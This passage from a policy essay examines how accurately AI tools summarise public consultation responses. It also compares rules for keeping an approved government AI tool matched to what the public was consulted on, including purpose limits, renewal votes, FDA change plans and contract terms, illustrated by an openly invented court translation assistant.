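Consult scored 0.76 in its first live test, on a Scottish Government consultation about cosmetic procedures, and reviewers left its themes unchanged for 60% of responses. It did better on a consultation about health and disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. It scored 0.816 there, and reviewers left its themes unchanged for 73% of responses, according to the UK government's evaluation. Two reviewers gave identical themes to only 65% of responses.

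Those results suggest that the tool sorts responses about as consistently as people do. The comparison may make the tool look better than it is, because a reviewer who starts from its sorting can let a doubtful choice stand. A blind test, in which people sort the responses without seeing the tool's version, avoids this. According to the UK government's summary, the Department for Transport tested its own tool both blind and in live use, and checked whether it was less accurate for people with particular protected characteristics.

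The amount of checking may also fall once officials trust the tool. Horton (2025), in *Government-built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days*, reported that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the output. That is about 1.6 seconds per response. In the Scottish test the median review took 23 seconds, according to Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation*, and at that pace 50,000 responses would take about 320 hours. The experts must have checked the themes and perhaps a sample of responses, which may be sensible, but people can have read only a small share of the responses.

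An F1 score is also a poor measure of how well a tool handles rare comments. If one respondent out of 50,000 notices that a benefits model treats a back payment as income, the sorting tool can correctly file the answer under "concerns about accuracy" and officials may never see the point. Sorting works well for finding out what many people think, but an agency that wants to find faults in the system it is consulting on needs a person, or a separate search, to look for unusual and specific claims.

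### Canada's consultation on its AI strategy

The Canadian government consulted the public on its national AI strategy from 1 to 31 October 2025. More than 11,300 people gave over 64,600 responses to 26 questions, according to *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) by ISED, the federal innovation ministry. ISED used four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to read the responses and identify themes. Human reviewers checked the results, and ISED said it had taken some of the report's text directly from the software, according to BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*.

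The Canadian government's summary of its AI consultation said that respondents strongly emphasised attracting and developing AI talent. It did not say who they were or how many agreed, as BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* pointed out. The law professor Michael Geist objected to the summary's picture of agreement in *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026). BetaKit journalists then analysed the responses themselves, and their *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* describes a public divided between the economic potential of AI and its risks. The minister's office did not comment on how the government had weighted the responses.

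The journalists could do this only because ISED had published the raw data. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa credits the ministry for publishing the data and for disclosing its use of AI. The respondents were not typical Canadians. According to ISED, 35% were in technology and cybersecurity and 10% in health care, so even a perfect summary would mostly describe the views of the people most involved with AI.

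### What a reader can check

Anyone can test a published response to a consultation without special access.

| What to look for | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The institution replied before the first real use | The tool expanded while the reply was pending |
| Changes | Both versions are public, and each change has a reason that cites a comment | The reply promises stronger safeguards but names none |
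| Refusals | The reply states the hardest objections and answers them | The reply lists themes and thanks everyone |
| Numbers | Figures separate claimants, suppliers and campaign letters | "Many respondents" or a single percentage in favour |
| Original responses | Anyone can download them | Only the summary is public |
| Use of AI | The institution names the tool and publishes a blind test | The only evidence is that officials reviewed the output |

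The quickest way to check whether anyone acted on the responses to a consultation is to follow one specific objection through to the finished tool. In Ofqual's 2020 consultation, the objection about improving schools appeared in the published report but did not change the tool.

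## Which rules could tie an approval to the tool the public was shown?

An objection can be traced through to the finished tool only if the tool then stays the same. Capability creep, the gradual expansion of what a tool can do, can leave an institution using a different tool from the one that was approved, even if nobody acts in bad faith.

Six rules could help tie an approval to the tool the public was shown: a written limit on what the tool may be used for, a new consultation after a significant modification, an expiry date with a renewal vote, a change plan agreed in advance, contract terms on supplier updates, and a ban that only a new consultation can lift. They differ in what triggers them and, more importantly, in who decides that the trigger has occurred. Even a strict rule does little if it relies on the institution to report its own breaches.

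### A court's assistant over three years

Suppose a court consults the public in late 2026 on an AI assistant that would translate its finished rulings. Lawyers warn about mistranslated legal terms, so the court promises that a human translator will check every translation. After the assistant goes into use in January 2027, four things happen.

- In September 2027 the supplier replaces the language model. The screen looks the same.
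- In March 2028 clerks who are short of time paste in case files and ask for summaries.
- In November 2028 they ask for bench memos to brief a judge before a hearing.
- In June 2029 a judge asks for a draft of the reasons in a routine case, edits it and signs it.

The court and its dates are invented, but the Federal Court of Canada routinely uses AI translation and has compared AI bench memos with its clerks' work.

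### A limit on purpose

A written purpose limit applies when somebody uses the tool for a task the limit doesn't allow. Oakland's surveillance ordinance contains such a limit, and Allegheny County wrote one for the scores it gives newborns. The police department or the county is the first to decide whether a use is new.

The wording of the limit determines which uses it allows. "The assistant translates finished rulings and has no other use" would rule out the summaries of March 2028, while "The assistant supports the court's work with documents" would allow everything up to the draft reasons. Even the strict wording needs enforcing, because a clerk can give a general language model a new task by typing one sentence. The court could have the supplier block every request except translation, or let an auditor read a sample of the requests.

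The EU's AI Act also relies on purpose, classifying many systems as high-risk according to the use that the provider, usually the supplier, intends for them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) state that the circumstances in which a court uses a system "are not decisive" for its classification. Clerks could therefore change what a tool does in practice without clearly changing its legal category.

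CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a company that gives all its staff a general assistant. Personnel staff start using it to summarise CVs and compare candidates, and it is unclear whether the company has created a high-risk recruitment tool. CERRE, a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, warns that a low threshold would impose a provider's duties on many ordinary users. That worry is fair for such a company but weaker for a court that promised the public a translation tool, because the court can tell its clerks what the assistant is for.

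### Fresh consultation after a significant modification

Current rules in the United States, Canada and the European Union all account for changes to a tool after approval, but none requires a new public consultation when a tool changes.

M-25-21, the current memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), defines a "significant modification" as an update to the AI, or to the conditions or context of its use, that meaningfully alters its impact and makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading to users, overseers or the people affected. A significant change of scope or purpose also counts. This is a good definition because it covers new uses by staff as well as new software from the supplier. The court's 2026 description would badly mislead anyone who read it in June 2029.

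The definition has little effect on consultation, however. OMB's 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, "strongly encouraged" agencies to seek feedback continually, especially after significant modifications. It also required a human review every year and after each significant modification, with new tests in real conditions. If a modification had made the other safeguards less effective, agencies had to "update or repeat" them as appropriate. Consultation was one of the safeguards for AI that affected people's rights, so a lawyer could have argued that agencies sometimes had to consult again, but this would have been difficult because the passage specifically on new feedback only encouraged it.

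M-25-21 dropped the encouragement to consult people again. An agency's impact assessment must now include a schedule for reassessing the tool and requirements for doing so after significant modifications. Monitoring must be able to detect changes to the tool or its context, and a reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the tool must look at the assessment. The public has no part in any of these steps. An agency may still consult people again, but the memorandum does not require or encourage it to do so after a modification.

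Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, published by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, requires departments to review and update the impact assessment on a schedule and whenever a system's functionality or scope changes. The new assessment may put the system at a higher impact level. The department's most senior official must approve a system at the third of the four levels before it operates, and the Treasury Board must approve one at the fourth.

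The Government of Canada's guide to the directive adds that a significant change may also require new versions of the privacy assessment, the security assessment, the legal advice and the analysis of effects on different groups. It does not mention consulting the public.

One of the EU AI Act's two updating duties covers the fundamental rights assessment that a public body makes before first use. If the body later "considers" that part of the assessment is out of date, it must take steps to update the information, according to the European Commission's *Article 27* page. This duty does not arise if the body never considers the question.

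The other duty falls on providers, who must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, and repeat the check after a "substantial modification". CERRE explains that this means a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 43* page shows that, for systems used by courts, the provider carries out the check without an outside body.

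EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change either updating duty. The amendments postponed the rules for this kind of high-risk system from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Rule | Trigger | Who decides at first | What must follow | New public consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-24-10, 2024 to 2025 | Significant modification | The agency | Review and new tests | Strongly encouraged |
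| M-25-21, since April 2025 | Significant modification | The agency | Reassessment under the agency's own plan | Not required |
| Canada's directive | A set schedule, or a change in functionality or scope | The department | An updated, published impact assessment | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | The body's view that its assessment is out of date | The public body using the system | Updated information | Not required |
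| EU AI Act, Article 43 | Substantial modification | The provider | A new conformity assessment | Not required |

Adding a duty to consult would not be enough without a fixed point of comparison. In November 2028 the court might decide that a bench memo is only a longer summary and so not a significant change, although the change from the translation tool of 2026 is obvious. The duty to keep documents up to date can make this worse. If the court has already rewritten its assessment to include summaries, the assessment will be at most slightly misleading when the memos arrive. A rule on fresh consultation should therefore compare the tool with the last version the public commented on. It should also let a body outside the institution, such as an oversight board or a bar association, call for a consultation.

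### An expiry date with a renewal vote

If an approval has an expiry date, use of the tool stops on that date unless a named body votes to continue it. This avoids arguments about definitions because the trigger is a date.

Expiry dates on approvals of automated tools are hard to find. San Diego reviews its surveillance technology every year, but approval doesn't lapse without a vote, so the police could keep using plate readers when the council apparently missed one. OMB's M-25-21 closes its council of chief AI officers after five years unless OMB extends it, but sets no end date for any of the tools.

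American surveillance law shows that an expiry date can end a power, but that a renewal vote is also an opportunity to enlarge it. Congress set an end date for section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 renewal also widened the range of companies that have to cooperate. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government had once used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, lapsed in March 2020 when the two houses of Congress failed to agree on an extension.

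A two-year approval from the court would expire in January 2029. By then the clerks would have been using summaries for ten months and bench memos for two. The renewal vote would help only if the court first had to publish an account of what the assistant does now, based on the assistant's logs. Otherwise the judges could renew "the assistant" and approve the new uses without discussing them. The draft reasons of June 2029 would come after the renewal, 19 months before the next vote.

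### A change plan agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has developed the most detailed process for approving changes in advance. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a major change to a device. This requirement suits hip implants better than software that its makers expect to retrain. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, and in December 2024 the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI software.

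In its plan, the manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans, and it knows that hospitals will buy new scanners. Its plan allows it to retrain the software on images from the new machines. It must then test the new version on scans it has not used for training, 200 of which show strokes. It can release the update only if the software finds at least 92% of those strokes without raising more false alarms than before. If the new version finds 186 strokes (93%) and raises no more false alarms, the company can release it. If it finds 182 (91%), hospitals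 keep the old version. Looking for tumours as well would fall outside the plan, because the guidance expects changes to stay within the device's intended use, so the company would have to go back to the FDA.

The company decides whether a change fits the plan, but it must use a threshold that the FDA accepted before anyone knew the results and keep records that the FDA can inspect. This is much stricter than asking an agency whether a change seems significant.

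The FDA took public comments on its draft guidance in 2023, but the public does not comment on each company's plan. A court that borrowed the idea would have to consult the public on its own plan along with the tool. The plan might allow a new translation model if human translators found no more serious errors in 200 test rulings than they had found with the old one. It might not allow any new tasks or data. If the old model made serious errors in six of the rulings and the new one in four, the September 2027 replacement could go ahead without another consultation. The summaries of March 2028 would need one because they are a new task.

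The AI Act has a similar provision for systems that keep learning after release. Changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the original assessment. For AI systems used in courts, however, the provider both writes and checks the plan, without the outside approval that makes the FDA's plans credible.

A plan for updating one tool can also fail to cover the update's effects on another. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The supplier updates the risk system under its agreed plan, making estimates for elderly patients more accurate. But the alarm system now receives a different range of estimates from those its makers tested it with, and it may perform worse although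 nobody has changed it. The same could happen if a court fed translated evidence into a separate summarising tool, so a good plan would require tests of every tool that uses the updated tool's output.

### Contract terms on supplier updates

A contract can make every new software release a trigger for reviewing the approval. The supplier knows exactly when it changes the software, so a new release is harder to dispute than a change in how staff use it.

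The 2023 text of Canada's directive required departments to obtain and keep every released version of proprietary software components used in a decision system. The government had to retain the right to test these components for an audit, an investigation or a court case, and it could authorise outsiders to review them. These terms would help an investigator find out which version had handled a particular application, but they don't give a department the right to refuse or delay an update. They also suit software installed on a department's own machines better than a language model run on a company's servers, since the company is unlikely to hand over copies.

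The July amendments, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), revised the rules on suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its AI model must specify in writing the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. If somebody else turns a company's system into a high-risk one, that company must also cooperate, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to become high-risk. If the translation supplier had included such a statement, the court could not require it to help make the assistant safe for bench memos.

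In M-25-21, the US Office of Management and Budget advises agencies to consider contract terms that prioritize continuous improvement and performance monitoring. Agencies have good reasons to want better software, but a supplier that improves its product every month will also move it further from the approved description each time.

The court could require 60 days' notice of any new model and the right to keep the old one until its translators had finished testing. It could also require new features to arrive switched off. These rules would deal with the September 2027 replacement but not the summaries, memos and draft reasons, because the model could already produce those whenever a clerk asked. Suppliers also retire old models, so the right to keep one would only delay its replacement.

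### A ban that only a new consultation can lift

A ban on a named task has a trigger that is easier to recognise than a significant modification. The Federal Court of Canada has promised not to use AI in its judgments without first consulting the public. Pennsylvania law similarly requires the state's sentencing commission to hold new hearings before it changes its risk-assessment tool.

A ban is stronger in a statute than in court policy, because a court can quickly withdraw its own policy, while a statutory ban lasts until legislators change it. To prevent a token consultation, the ban could set a minimum comment period, specify which test results the court must publish and require a written reply to comments before the new use begins.

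A ban on AI-drafted reasons would stop the judge in June 2029, but it would not cover bench memos unless it named them, and people may not have thought to ask about memos in 2026. A list of permitted tasks excludes uses that nobody foresaw, which a ban cannot do.

### Which device catches which step?

The table treats each device separately, on the assumption that the purpose limit and the change plan permit only translation, that the ban covers only the drafting of reasons, and that the court logs what staff ask the assistant to do.

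| Device | New model, September 2027 | Summaries, March 2028 | Bench memos, November 2028 | Draft reasons, June 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose limit | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consultation after a significant modification | Only if the court finds that the model alters the tool's impact | Yes, if the court admits the new use | Doubtful, if the court compares memos with summaries | Probably |
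| Expiry after two years | 16 months late | 10 months late | 2 months late | 19 months late |
| Agreed change plan | Yes, by a test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supplier terms | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban | No | No | No | Yes |

The change plan does best partly because it contains a purpose limit. Without the logs, neither rule would catch the summaries, since nobody outside the clerks' office would know about them. The expiry date works slowly, but it still works when people have forgotten the other rules, if renewal requires a new description. A court that wanted a simple package could publish a short list of permitted tasks, attach a change plan for new models and let the approval lapse after two years.

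Under EU law, the line between high-risk and other uses would fall somewhere within the second step. The Commission's draft guidelines place anonymising a judgment, transcribing a hearing and building a chronology from the evidence outside the high-risk category, and translating a finished ruling probably belongs with them. A system is likely to be high-risk if it identifies and summarises the relevant legal aspects of a text, suggests how precedents apply to the facts (as a bench memo normally would), or drafts reasons.

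If the court turned its translation tool into a memo writer, it could become the provider of a high-risk system and have to assess it. If it then moved from memos to writing reasons for judgments, it might not have to assess the system again. Both tasks help a judge apply the law, and if the first assessment had described the system that way, the court could argue that it had foreseen the change.

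### What the devices cost

Consulting the public after every change would be unworkable. The British Home Office's consultation on facial recognition was open for ten weeks, and ministers promised a response within another twelve. At that pace, a court whose supplier released four models a year would need 88 weeks of consultation and response for each year of updates. It would either stop updating the tool or stop taking the public's answers seriously.

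Repeated consultations would tire the public sooner than the court. People who have been through only one court case probably won't answer a fifth consultation on the same assistant. Reviewers can be overloaded too, as San Diego's backlog of surveillance tools showed. Narrower consultations would reduce the burden. EU product rules, which CERRE cites as a model, do not require manufacturers to retest parts of a product that a modification doesn't affect. Similarly, the court could ask only about summaries in 2028, without reopening the settled questions about translation.

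Security fixes need an exception like the one in Canada's guide, since a court can't leave a known vulnerability unpatched while it collects public comments. The AI Act is less clear on this point. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page lists a change of operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance and so require a new assessment.

An exception for fixes can also become a loophole if the supplier packages a security patch with a new model. Draft EU guidance on cybersecurity law, which CERRE describes, addresses this with a test of whether an update introduces new or greater risks that the original assessment did not anticipate. The court could install an urgent patch at once, publish a note about it within a week, and repeat its 200-ruling test afterwards. If serious errors had increased, it could keep the patch but suspend the assistant and send the rulings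 to human translators.

Strict rules about changing an approved tool encourage vague descriptions, and this is the hardest problem to control. CERRE observes that a provider can choose how broadly to define its system in the first assessment, which determines who bears the burden of reassessment later. A court that expects to be bound by its description will be tempted to consult on "AI support for court documents" instead of an AI translator. Respondents would then have little to comment on, and the approval would cover almost anything.

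English law offers a partial defence, because a judge could find a consultation unlawful if it did not give people enough information to respond intelligently. The FDA's approach is more practical, because it expects a manufacturer's plan to describe specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A consultation paper for the court's assistant could similarly state which tasks the tool will and will not perform, and how many errors in 200 rulings would make the court switch it off.
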